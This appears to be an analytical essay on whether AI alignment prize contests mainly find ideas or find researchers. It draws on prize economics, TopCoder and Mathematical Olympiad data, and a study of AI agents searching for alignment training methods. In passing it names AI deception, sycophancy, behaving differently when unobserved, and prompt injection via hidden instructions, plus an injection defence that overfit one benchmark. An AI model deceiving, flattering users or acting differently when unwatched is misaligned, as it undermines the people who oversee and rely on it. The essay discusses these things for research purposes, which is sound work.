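# Are alignment contests for finding ideas or finding people?

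## What an alignment contest is and what it can produce

An alignment contest is an open call that pays prizes for the best submitted work on a problem in AI alignment. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes alignment research as the study of how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. One problem in the field is that a system can learn the wrong goal from training that looked fine. For example, a game-playing program trained on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn only to run right, and will then run past a coin placed elsewhere.

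Contests on problems like this go back at least to Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), who announced $5,000 for publicly posted work that advanced the understanding of alignment. The sums have grown since. A 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe, paid $274,000 to 32 winners, according to the forum LessWrong. AI Alignment Awards, which ran two contests, offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional submission, though it expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. The sums in proposals are much larger. In 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities did a quick study of a contest that would pay out tens of millions of dollars or more. Delaney (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, mentions a grand prize of perhaps billions for "solving alignment", although he doubts that one big prize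 at the end is the best approach.

Some people who favour alignment contests value the submissions, while others value finding the people who wrote them. The evidence on who is right covers only a handful of contests and comes mostly from people who ran or entered them.

### Prizes, grants and job applications

*Innovation inducement prizes*, Williams's review of the economics literature, calls prizes a "pull" mechanism because they reward a finished result, and research grants a "push" mechanism because they subsidise the inputs. In practice, they differ mostly in when the judging happens. UK AISI's first grant round drew more than 800 applications. Its staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. The full proposals then went to expert reviewers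 and a moderation board, and 60 projects were funded. The reviewers were judging plans and the people behind them, because the research had not yet been done.

In a contest, judges assess finished work, so entrants bear the risk that it turns out badly. This suits a sponsor who cannot tell in advance whom to back. The *Literature review of innovation prizes and their use* lists as one benefit of prizes that a sponsor can set a goal without choosing the approach or the team most likely to reach it. Challenge Works (2026), which promotes challenge prizes and so has a stake in the conclusion, adds that freedom of approach attracts unconventional innovators. Delaney argues that applicants know things about their own prospects that they may be unable to convey credibly to a funder, and that with a prize they don't have to convince anyone beforehand.

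Entrants have to fund their own work, though, so contests that are nominally open to anyone are roughly limited to people with time to spare. Delaney concedes that some would-be entrants are too poor or too cautious to work for months on the chance of a prize. Williams cites an argument that academics may only be able to do prize work when it complements research that someone else already supports.

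Alignment contests also differ from most inducement prizes, which, Williams writes, depend on a sponsor who can define the desired product beforehand. Delaney doubts that anyone can do this in enough detail for alignment. An organiser can instead pay for the entries that judges think are best, so a contest can award prizes even when nobody has solved anything.

Some funders award prizes without taking entries. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes grants, along with at least $100,000 in retroactive prizes for the year's best work on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction from its operators. Researchers need not apply for the prizes, because the fund's organiser watches the places where such work appears. This is hardly a contest, and the prizes will mostly reach people who already publish where he looks.

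Like a grant application, a job application is judged before the work is done, but the employer usually has less to go on. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 for short essays and said openly, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, that the point was to hire a research collaborator. He wrote that advertising the job would have got him 1,000 résumés that gave no clue whether an applicant was good at synthesising technical arguments. His prize was not an alignment contest, but the same reasoning applies to one. The trading firm Jane Street reasoned similarly about a puzzle that challenged readers to work out what a neural network was computing. According to its *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?*, anyone who could solve the puzzle had a decent chance of fitting in at the firm.

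Unlike a job application, a contest commits neither side to anything. Patel allowed entries from people with no interest in the job, and he warned that winning would not guarantee an offer. He received more than 600 essays. The winners he named in *Blog prize winners* were an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins, the co-founder of an AI start-up and a master's student at Harvard. Two of the three already had demanding jobs, so the person who wrote the best essay may well not be the best available recruit.

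### Two claims that could be false

One view is that a contest is worth running because of idea discovery, meaning its yield of correct, useful ideas that the organisers did not already have. This claim is false for a given contest if every entry is wrong, useless or already known to the organisers. It is also false if the contest yields a few good ideas but they are worth less than the prize money and the hours that judges and entrants put in.

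The other view is that a contest is worth its cost because of talent discovery, which means identifying people who can do good alignment research and then hiring or funding them. This claim fails if nobody follows up with the promising entrants, if the people hired because of their entries turn out to be poor researchers, or if the organisers would have found and hired the same people anyway.

An alignment contest can produce ideas and information about the people who entered. If the organisers lost every entrant's name after the judging, they would still have the ideas. With only a ranked list of authors, they could contact the best entrants but would have no ideas to publish. A contest can succeed at both or neither, and some organisers hope for both. ALTER, a non-profit that works on AI safety, offered $50,000 for the best contribution to one mathematical research agenda in alignment,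 and told entrants that it might also offer the winners research positions.

What a contest can produce depends a good deal on who enters. A newcomer is an entrant whom nobody was already paying or funding to work on alignment. In Rethink Priorities' study, Marie Buhl, a researcher there, comments that a big prize would have much impact only if a large proportion of participants came from outside the field, since otherwise it would only redirect existing alignment work towards certain problems. Organisers do not always get newcomers. In *Announcement*, the post that closed the first round of the 2017 prize, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano gave the top award to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the older alignment organisations, for a taxonomy of the ways in which optimising for a proxy can go wrong. His entry may well have been the best of the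 forty-odd submitted, but it can't have shown the field that he could do alignment research, because he was already at an institute that did it.

### What talent discovery is not

Contests have other effects on people, and it is easy to count them as talent discovery by mistake.

The training effect is what entrants learn by taking part, and it can benefit them whether or not they win. One reader commented under the results post of AI Alignment Awards that the contest "forced me to read more on how complex the alignment problem is". Training is different from discovery, which is when other people find out what an entrant can do. A contest could teach a hundred students a great deal and leave its organisers with no idea which of them to hire. The two effects are hard to tell apart afterwards. If a former entrant is doing good alignment work three years later, the contest may have taught her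 or helped others discover her, or she may already have been on her way into the field.

A contest can also publicize the field, making alignment better known or more respectable among people who never enter. Raising awareness was one of the two aims that AI Alignment Awards announced. Rethink Priorities lists added prestige among the ways a large prize might help, but cautions that big cash prizes and prestige correlate only weakly. For publicity, it hardly matters who wins or why. A commenter on *Announcement*, the post on the second round of the 2017 prize, pointed out that if the goal is to make useful contributions more prestigious, it makes no difference whether the prize led the winning authors to do the work.

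The hardest effect to separate from talent discovery is endorsement, where a prize helps somebody already known to get funded. Suppose a funder already thinks well of a researcher's papers but needs something to show a sceptical board, and she then wins a prize. She gets the money and appears on a list of "winners who went on to receive funding", but the funder has learned nothing from the prize. If the funder had never heard of her and read her work only because she won, that would be talent discovery, but the two cases look identical from outside. Endorsement can also help with immigration. In a comment under the forum copy of Delaney's post, OscarD (2026, *AI safety prizes*) notes that winning prizes, and even judging them, is helpful for visas.

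People who study prizes in other fields make similar distinctions. The British government's *Evidence Review* of environmental innovation prizes lists three separate effects of awards for new business ideas: generating media attention, identifying new and diverse problem-solvers, and bringing in investment. Of these, only identifying problem-solvers comes close to talent discovery.

### Purposes and results

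Organisers announce a purpose for a contest and may have another that they keep private or mention only in passing. The contest's actual effects may differ from both. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, ran an essay contest to find considerations that could change its views on how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. It received 135 submissions. When a reader asked about the outcome, an organiser replied in the comments on the results post that he would not read the winning entries as having moved the judges' views "a ton".

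Descriptions of a contest's purpose can also differ depending on who gives them. ARC, which organised the ELK contest, wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that helping people to understand the problem was "a major purpose". Holden Karnofsky, who had reviewed a draft of ARC's write-up of the problem, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires". Neither purpose was hidden, and some organisers state openly that they are recruiting. *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas* asks for help with what its author calls an "AI alignment talent search contest". Outsiders can only infer purposes that organisers keep private.

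A contest's stated aim, its organizer's private aim and its actual effect can all differ. Suppose a small institute offers $60,000 for a reliable way to tell whether an AI system behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. The director's announcement mentions only finding a method, but she doubts that anyone will find one. She has two vacancies and wants to see who copes well with a hard, badly defined problem. Ninety entries arrive, and none of the methods works. The three best come from researchers who have good jobs elsewhere and don't want to move, so she hires nobody. Meanwhile, two university lecturers have set the problem to their classes, and thirty students who had never read a paper on alignment spend a term on it. The director didn't plan this training effect and might never hear about it.

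In a variant of this example, the eleventh-place entry comes from a physics student. Her method fails like all the others, but she has spotted the flaw herself and explained it better than the judges could. The director hires her, and she turns out to be very good. The contest has still produced no usable solution, so if its value lies in the submissions, the institute has wasted $60,000 and several weeks of judging. The money may have been well spent if the value lies in what the institute learns about the entrants, depending on what it would have cost to find her another way.

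The disagreement also affects how a contest should be run. An organiser who wants ideas has no reason to turn away established researchers, and can stop reading an entry at the first fatal error. One who wants people would rather hear from newcomers, needs to know who in a team did what, and has to read failed entries closely because a promising person may have written one. The goal also affects how costs are counted. Rethink Priorities counts participants' time as a cost of a big prize "if the challenge fails to make intellectual progress", a condition that makes more sense for a contest seeking ideas than for one seeking people.

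One risk of having two standards is that an organiser whose contest produced no ideas can say afterwards that the real aim was to find people. That claim is hard to contradict because there is little record of private aims, but the organiser should then be able to name the people the contest found and say who hired or funded them.

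## When a contest can be said to have found a solution

An organiser who says that a contest found an idea should be able to name the idea and defend it. The idea counts as a discovery only if the organisers did not already have it, it survives scrutiny, someone builds on it, and it would not have appeared soon anyway. A counterexample or a useful dataset can meet all four conditions, so the standard is far lower than solving alignment. The conditions can be awkward to apply.

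### Hard cases for the four conditions

Most good entries recombine published work, which makes it hard to say whether an idea was new to the organisers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) includes an experienced researcher's proposal for stopping a small language model from saying things it knows to be false when a user pressures it. The method trains the model to answer a question asked under pressure the way it answers the same question asked plainly. The researcher acknowledged that others had already tried this method on the same model for a related failing, and added a way of choosing training examples and a set of controls. If a contest had received this proposal, an organiser who knew the earlier work could fairly claim to have had the main idea already. The additions were new, but they would count as a discovery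 only if they made the method work better. Organisers can avoid some of these disputes by writing down the approaches they know before they open any entries.

An entry can also pass its judges' test and fail others that matter just as much. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model processes. The agents tried to raise the model's score on a single benchmark, and their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so on one of them the training made the model worse. Organisers who judged entries on the first benchmark alone would have announced a winner and believed they had a defence. Scrutiny therefore has to include tests that entrants could not prepare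 for. If a proposal exists only on paper, competent people have to try seriously to break it, because an entry may go unrefuted for a year just because nobody has examined it.

Citations are weak evidence that anyone has built on an idea. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which studies tasks where language models do worse when they reason for longer, cites as background the datasets from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. It then introduces its own evaluation tasks. The contest entries helped motivate this work, as did earlier studies that reported the same kind of pattern without any contest. A stricter test is whether later researchers would have had to work differently if the entry had not existed. Running new experiments on an entrant's dataset clearly meets this test, but mentioning it in a background section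 may not.

Even an idea that is correct, new and widely used may owe little to the contest. Suppose an entrant points out a flaw in a popular training method in March, and a group that has never heard of the contest publishes the same flaw in June. The contest brought the idea forward by three months. That is worth a lot if dozens of researchers would otherwise have spent those months on the flawed method, and very little if nobody was using it. Usually there is no rival publication, and the organiser has to guess how much later the idea would have appeared without the contest. The entrant may even have already had the result and been about to post it.

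### Contests as search

The main argument for using contests to find ideas is that a sponsor may need only one good idea. In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) argue that a research department would rather have one outstanding idea and a hundred bad ones than 101 good ones, whereas a sales manager would not want one star and a hundred failures. If only the best entry matters, each additional independent entry helps, even when the typical entry is poor.

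Simple statistics give a sense of how much it helps. Suppose the quality of entries follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each entry is an independent draw. The expected quality of the best of n entries is then

E[best of n] = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution. This comes to about 1.97 for 25 entries and 2.75 for 200. Attracting and reading eight times as many entries therefore improves the expected winner by 0.78 standard deviations. The sponsor would do equally well by keeping the original 25 entrants and somehow improving each one's work by that amount.

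Alignment contests may not meet the assumptions behind these figures. Entrants who have read the same forum posts will often try the same few approaches, so their entries tend to succeed or fail together. If the quality of any two entries has a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 200 falls to 1.94, slightly worse than the best of 25 independent ones. The figures also depend on the shape of the distribution. Terwiesch and Xu's model uses a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail. With that distribution, the best of 25 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 200 about 4.1. Nobody knows which curve describes alignment ideas better. The calculation also assumes that the extra entrants are as able as the first ones, that they don't discourage anyone, and that judges can tell which entry is best.

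Discouragement is the assumption that economists have studied most. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, the quality of a solution depends on the solver's expertise, on effort (with diminishing returns) and on luck:

vᵢ = maxⱼ {βᵢ + r(eᵢ) + εᵢⱼ}.

Here βᵢ is solver i's expertise, r(eᵢ) is the return on effort eᵢ, and εᵢⱼ is the luck of the solver's j-th trial, of which only the best counts. Effort and trials both use up the solver's resources. As more rivals enter, each solver becomes less likely to win and so puts in less effort. Earlier economists had concluded from this that sponsors should restrict entry, in some models to two competitors. Terwiesch and Xu show that a larger field also brings more varied solutions, which partly offsets the lower effort and sometimes more than makes up for it. A sponsor can recover some of the lost effort by making the award depend on how good the winning solution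 is, instead of fixing it in advance.

The model requires that the sponsor can describe the problem clearly and that solutions can be rated on a single scale. It distinguishes jobs where expertise settles the outcome, trial-and-error problems where solvers can test their work before submitting it, and "ideation" projects, such as designing a logo, where solvers learn how good their work is only from the sponsor's reaction. A call for alignment proposals looks most like ideation, except that judges may be wrong about whether a proposal they like would work. A sponsor choosing a logo doesn't face that risk, because the logo it likes best is the best one for its purposes.

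### Rivalry and effort on TopCoder

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested the trade-off using 645 problems from contests held between 2001 and 2007 on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve algorithmic problems. In each contest, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and automated tests scored their code. TopCoder divided the competitors, typically several hundred, into virtual rooms of no more than 20, and they were mainly trying to beat the others in their room. Room sizes varied, partly because some people who had registered did not turn up, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller rooms working on the same problem, while adjusting for the competitors' past ratings. This gave them 9,661 observations, each one room's results on one problem.

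Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points, compared with a typical room average of 283. Scores at the 90th percentile fell by 9.4 points, but the winning score fell by only 0.9, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. They conclude that rivalry reduced everyone's effort, while each extra person also gave the room another chance at an exceptional solution. The two effects roughly cancelled out for the winning score.

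The effect of adding competitors depended on the problem. About half the problems drew on one area of knowledge and had fairly standard solutions, and on these each extra competitor lowered the winning score by about 5.5 points. On problems that combined several areas, each extra competitor raised the winning score by about 2.2 points. One of these was to calculate the probability that a basketball team would score, which required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 passed the tests. Boudreau and colleagues recommend free entry only for highly uncertain problems.

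Alignment problems are surely uncertain in this sense, so the study gives some support to keeping alignment contests open, but not much. In 99% of the rooms there were between 15 and 20 competitors, so the results concern adding five people and are little guide to going from 25 entrants to 200. The gain of 2.2 points is the sum of two estimates with standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1. TopCoder's competitors could also see their rivals' names and ratings, whereas someone who spends a month on an alignment proposal usually has to guess how many others are doing the same.

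### One prize or ten

How a sponsor divides the money may affect what entrants attempt. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, report an experiment they ran in Mexico with the life-sciences company Thermo Fisher Scientific. The 184 people who signed up competed as 93 individuals and 39 teams. They had 54 hours to work out how digital technology could give small clinics and laboratories access to high-quality medical equipment. After the teams had formed, the researchers randomly assigned half of the 132 contestants to compete for a single prize of $15,000 and the other half for ten prizes with the same total, ranging from $6,000 down to $600. Three judges rated each entry without knowing which prizes it was eligible for.

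About a third of the contestants in each group submitted something, 42 entries in all. Entries competing for the single prize were more novel, averaging 3.21 on the researchers' measure against 2.61 for the others (p = 0.042). Their overall quality was also higher, at 2.78 against 2.43, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

Graff Zivin and Lyons conclude that the prize structure affects teams much more than individuals, but the evidence for this is thin. Among teams, novelty was 3.38 with one prize and 2.72 with ten (p = 0.095), while among individuals it was 2.91 and 2.52 (p = 0.405). The effect on teams was therefore 0.27 points larger, but the reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.56 points in that difference. There were 23 team entries and 19 individual ones, about half as many as the researchers had planned.

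The result suggests that a sponsor who wants unusual ideas should concentrate the prize money. The ELK contest instead spread its money over 32 prizes and some smaller honourable mentions. But novelty in the experiment meant differing from products on the market, and an alignment idea can be highly original and still wrong.

### Whether judges can recognise the best entry

TopCoder could check a program by running it, but most alignment proposals have no agreed check, and the argument for more entries weakens quickly when judges are unreliable. Still assuming normally distributed quality and independent entries, if judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the entry they rank first out of 200 has an expected quality 1.37 standard deviations above the average. That is half the figure for perfect judges, and a perfect judge would do about as well with seven entries. The winner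 will also look better than it is, because its score will be about 2.75 standard deviations above the average.

Adding judges helps if their mistakes are independent, but much less if they share a blind spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise, and that its outputs can look compelling while containing critical errors that nobody detects. The paper is about research by AI agents, but the worry also applies to contests because it concerns what reviewers can see, whoever did the work. A bigger contest could make the problem worse, since 200 proposals are more likely than 25 to include one that is wrong in a way the judges find persuasive, and they may choose it.

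### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Judging is easier when organisers can measure what they asked for. The Inverse Scaling Prize, held in 2022, invited datasets on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. Entrants submitted at least 300 test examples, along with results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers then ran the entries on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one family of models. They also hired people to check the answers. Without that check, an entrant could have produced the pattern by labelling true statements false and false ones true.

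The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds, 50 in the first and 49 in the second. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each, one more than planned, and so paid out $55,000 of a $250,000 pool. No entry met the criteria for the $100,000 grand prize or any of the five second prizes of $20,000. Awarding the prizes still required judgment as well as measurement, because they depended on the importance of a result as well as its strength.

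The winning tasks were mostly easy for people. In one, called Memo Trap, the model had to write a phrase that began like a famous quotation but ended differently, and larger models were more likely to write the original ending. McKenzie and colleagues published the eleven datasets and used them, along with examples from earlier research, to identify four probable causes of inverse scaling. One was that larger models rely more on sequences they have memorised and less on the instructions in the prompt.

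Many of the trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then recovered as models grew, and on the remaining one it improved. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the last four trends flat or U-shaped. On several tasks, however, the largest model still did no better than the smallest, so a reversal did not mean that the task was solved. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what current systems get wrong.

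The contest still has a good claim to have found ideas. Its organisers did not have these datasets, although earlier studies had reported inverse scaling elsewhere. Scrutiny confirmed that performance fell over the range of models tested, but showed that on most of the tasks it did not keep falling in larger models. Wei and colleagues built on the entries by running new experiments on all eleven, though they were not complete outsiders, since Najoung Kim is an author of both papers. It is harder to say how soon somebody else would have found similar tasks. The contest also asked for examples of a problem, which are easier to check than a remedy.

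### Human ideas and automated search

When there is a score to aim at, a sponsor may no longer need entrants to get many tries. Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, tested this in August 2026 on ten well-known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of the literature and proposed a training method. They tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring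 method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

For comparison, the researchers paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The research team then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the seven, every human idea scored zero after the researchers applied the check on general abilities.

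Chen and colleagues caution that this is not a direct comparison, because the agents could repeatedly see their results and revise, while the people could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Even without noise, much of this result would follow from the best-of-n argument. People supplied about four ideas for each failure, and if human and machine ideas had been independent draws from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can make many useful attempts than that any one of their ideas is better than a person's. The researchers add that their participants may not represent the strongest people in the field, whom open contests are meant to attract.

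Another result from the study is less encouraging for anyone who wants to buy ideas. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. All the agents had read the same kind of literature survey, so they may already have known much of what the human ideas offered. On disguised harmful requests, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search broader at first, but the advantage disappeared after about 20 methods.

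Paying people for untested proposals is hard to justify for failures like these. Eight hours of work on one idea costs $1,200 at the study's rate. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so five agents running for 6.4 hours cost around $130, not counting GPU time or the work of preparing the benchmarks. An entry that such a search would surpass within a day also does badly on the last of the four conditions, because something better would have appeared soon anyway.

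The same conclusion does not follow for problems without a benchmark. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that existing tests can measure, and say their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Agents have no score to improve there, but contest judges also have trouble picking a winner. Contests for ideas look most promising where an entry is much easier to check than to produce and nobody has automated the search. New kinds of failure are a plausible example, and the Inverse Scaling Prize showed that outsiders can supply them in a form organisers can test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine the results. This opening for contests may not last, since they also propose tools that would automatically turn a few examples of a new failure into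 a benchmark.

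## What a contest entry shows about the person who wrote it

Even a failed entry can reveal a good researcher, like the physics student in the earlier example. The argument for running contests to find people has four premises:

1. People differ widely in how well they can do alignment research.
2. CVs, degrees and references miss some of the able ones.
3. A contest entry shows how able its author is.
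4. Organisers act on what they learn, by hiring or funding people they would otherwise have missed.

All four have to hold.

### How much people differ

Research output is very unequal, even among people who all excelled at school. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. By 2015 these competitors averaged 3.3 publications in mathematics and 35 citations each, but one had 264 publications and one had more than 11,000 citations.

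Much of that spread has nothing to do with ability. Only 22% of the group took a doctorate in mathematics, and participants from low-income countries published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same Olympiad score. Higher scorers also did better than lower scorers from the same country, so differences remain between people of similar background. One could still argue that the alignment field would do better to improve researchers' circumstances than to search for gifted people, but an organiser who hires a promising entrant can provide a salary and a supervisor and can't provide ability.

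It is less clear how much these differences matter in alignment. If the field mainly needs more people to run experiments designed by others, a researcher who is well above average may not add much. Alignment doesn't have the long record of careers that mathematics has, so organisers have to guess.

### Whom credentials miss

Experience is a poor guide to who will do a job well. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, summarise decades of hiring research and report almost no relation between years of job experience and performance. Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, describes a take-home programming test he wrote for Anthropic. Several of the company's best performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on the available chips, came straight from undergraduate degrees, and he writes that their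 scores on the test gave the company the confidence to hire them.

But a contest may miss the same people that CVs miss. Calaway, an economist who studied American school mathematics competitions, concludes that many exceptional students go unnoticed because they have no mentor nearby. Someone who has never met an alignment researcher may not hear about an alignment contest, or may not believe it is meant for her. Sackett and colleagues also warn that tests of job skills generally don't suit recruits who will learn those skills after they are hired, and many newcomers to alignment are in that position.

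The premise can still hold, because a contest doesn't have to reach everyone, only some people whom a CV search would miss. An organiser could check whether it does by asking a colleague to rank the entrants on their CVs alone before judging starts. If the people with the best entries also come top of that ranking, the organiser has learned little from the contest beyond what was in the CVs.

### Entries as work-sample tests

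A contest entry resembles a work-sample test, a hiring test in which candidates do part of the job. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) explains the reasoning behind such tests, which is that they sample the performance the employer wants to predict. An intelligence test, by contrast, is only a sign that somebody might perform well.

Psychologists express how well a test predicts performance as a correlation coefficient:

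r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y).

Here X is the test score, Y is later performance, cov(X, Y) measures how far the two rise and fall together, and σ_X and σ_Y are their standard deviations. The coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If scores and performance are both expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the best linear prediction of someone's performance is r times her score. With a correlation of 0.3, a person who scores two standard deviations above average has an expected performance 0.6 standard deviations above average. If both quantities are also normally distributed and we pick two people at random, the one with the higher score will perform better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if we chose by coin toss.

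For years the standard estimate of the correlation between work sample tests and job performance was 0.54, from a review published in 1974. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lowered it to 0.33, using 54 studies collected in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth and colleagues, 2005). The average correlation in those studies was 0.26. Sackett and colleagues adjusted it upward because supervisors' ratings of performance are unreliable, which makes the observed correlation smaller than the real one.

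The new figure may still be somewhat low. All but one of the 54 studies tested people who already had the job. These people had been through a hiring process and may be more alike than applicants are, which would weaken the correlation. Sackett and colleagues think this effect is usually small. The psychologists Oh, Le and Roth identify conditions under which it matters, but Sackett and colleagues reply that those conditions are rare.

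Nobody seems to have calculated such a figure for alignment contests. It could be lower, because judges of alignment proposals are probably less reliable than people marking a typing or welding test, and because entrants choose themselves and so may be fairly similar. It could also be higher, because an entry can represent weeks of work on a real research problem, which is closer to the job than most hiring tests are. A correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable guess.

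### What the top score predicts

Suppose 200 people enter a contest, and the correlation between an entry's score and its author's later research performance is 0.3. By the best-of-n calculation, the top entry's score will be about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The expected performance of its author is

r × E[best of 200] = 0.3 × 2.75 ≈ 0.8

standard deviations above that of the average entrant. So the organiser has an outstanding entry from someone who is probably a moderately good researcher. There is about a one in five chance that the winner is a worse researcher than the average entrant, and only about a 3% chance that she is the best of the 200. An entry usually comes top partly because of things that won't recur, such as a problem that happened to suit its author or a judge who liked the approach.

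If the judges have scored the entries correctly, an organiser who wants ideas gets the full 2.75, while one who wants people gets 0.8.

The same calculation works for other ways of choosing among 200 people. The correlations below are the averages Sackett and colleagues report for ordinary jobs. The true correlation varies between workplaces, and they estimate that it falls below the low value in about one case in ten.

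| Method | Average correlation | Low value | Expected performance of the top scorer among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 1.10 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| General mental ability test | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.19 |

Like the best-of-n calculation, the example assumes normal distributions and independent entrants. It also assumes that score predicts performance as well among the best entrants as among the rest, and that the winner would accept a job. The baseline matters most, because the 0.8 is measured from the average entrant, not the average alignment researcher. If the average entrant is one standard deviation worse than the average researcher, the winner is probably still a little worse than that researcher.

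### Adding an interview

An organiser can improve considerably on 0.8 standard deviations by treating the contest as a first stage. Suppose she gives structured interviews to the 20 entrants who scored highest, asking everyone the same planned questions and scoring the answers. Suppose also that interview scores have a correlation of 0.42 with later performance (Sackett and colleagues' average) and 0.2 with entry scores (an assumption). If she weights the two scores in the best way and picks the person with the highest combined score, that person's expected performance is about 1.25 standard deviations above the average entrant's. Interviewing all 200 entrants would raise this only to 1.3.

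The result depends on how well the interview predicts performance. If the correlation between them is 0.18, the low value in the table, the person she picks has an expected performance of only about 0.9, and the interviews are hardly worth holding. A paid trial project might work better than an interview because it adds a second, longer sample of the person's work.

If the organiser skipped the contest and gave structured interviews to 20 of the same people chosen at random, the best of them would have an expected performance of about 0.78, almost the same as the contest achieves without interviews. A contest used just to find people is therefore worth running only if it is cheaper than 20 interviews, reaches people who would never have applied for an interview, or feeds into a second stage.

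### The Mathematical Olympiad as evidence

The Olympiad data can be used to test whether a contest score predicts a research career. Participants attempt six problems worth seven points each, and the average score in Agarwal and Gaule's sample was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Among participants from the same country and year, each additional point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. For the doctorate, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with an outcome about 0.28 standard deviations higher, close to the 0.3 in the example.

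Even when a correlation is modest, differences at the very top can be large. Gold medallists who took a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the field's highest honour, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. That multiple is imprecise because the sample included only 145 such medallists and fewer than a dozen Fields Medal winners. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, found that medallists across all the science Olympiads had won 5% of major science prizes, ten times the rate for undergraduates at the ten best universities. Agarwal and Gaule (2026), in *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, cite a later version of that research with figures about twice as high, so the size of the advantage appears to depend on how one counts.

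Agarwal and Gaule tested whether the medals themselves helped people's careers by comparing participants who had just reached the score for a medal, or for a better medal, with participants who had just missed it. The better medal raised the chance of a doctorate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, but it suggests that scores predicted careers mainly because of what they measured.

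Alignment contests lack several features of the Olympiad. Olympiad problems all have known solutions, and markers can agree on how many points an answer deserves. Mathematics also has a long record of publications, citations and prizes that Olympiad scores can be checked against, whereas people in alignment still disagree about which research is good. Agarwal and Gaule point out that research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses, which the Olympiad doesn't test.

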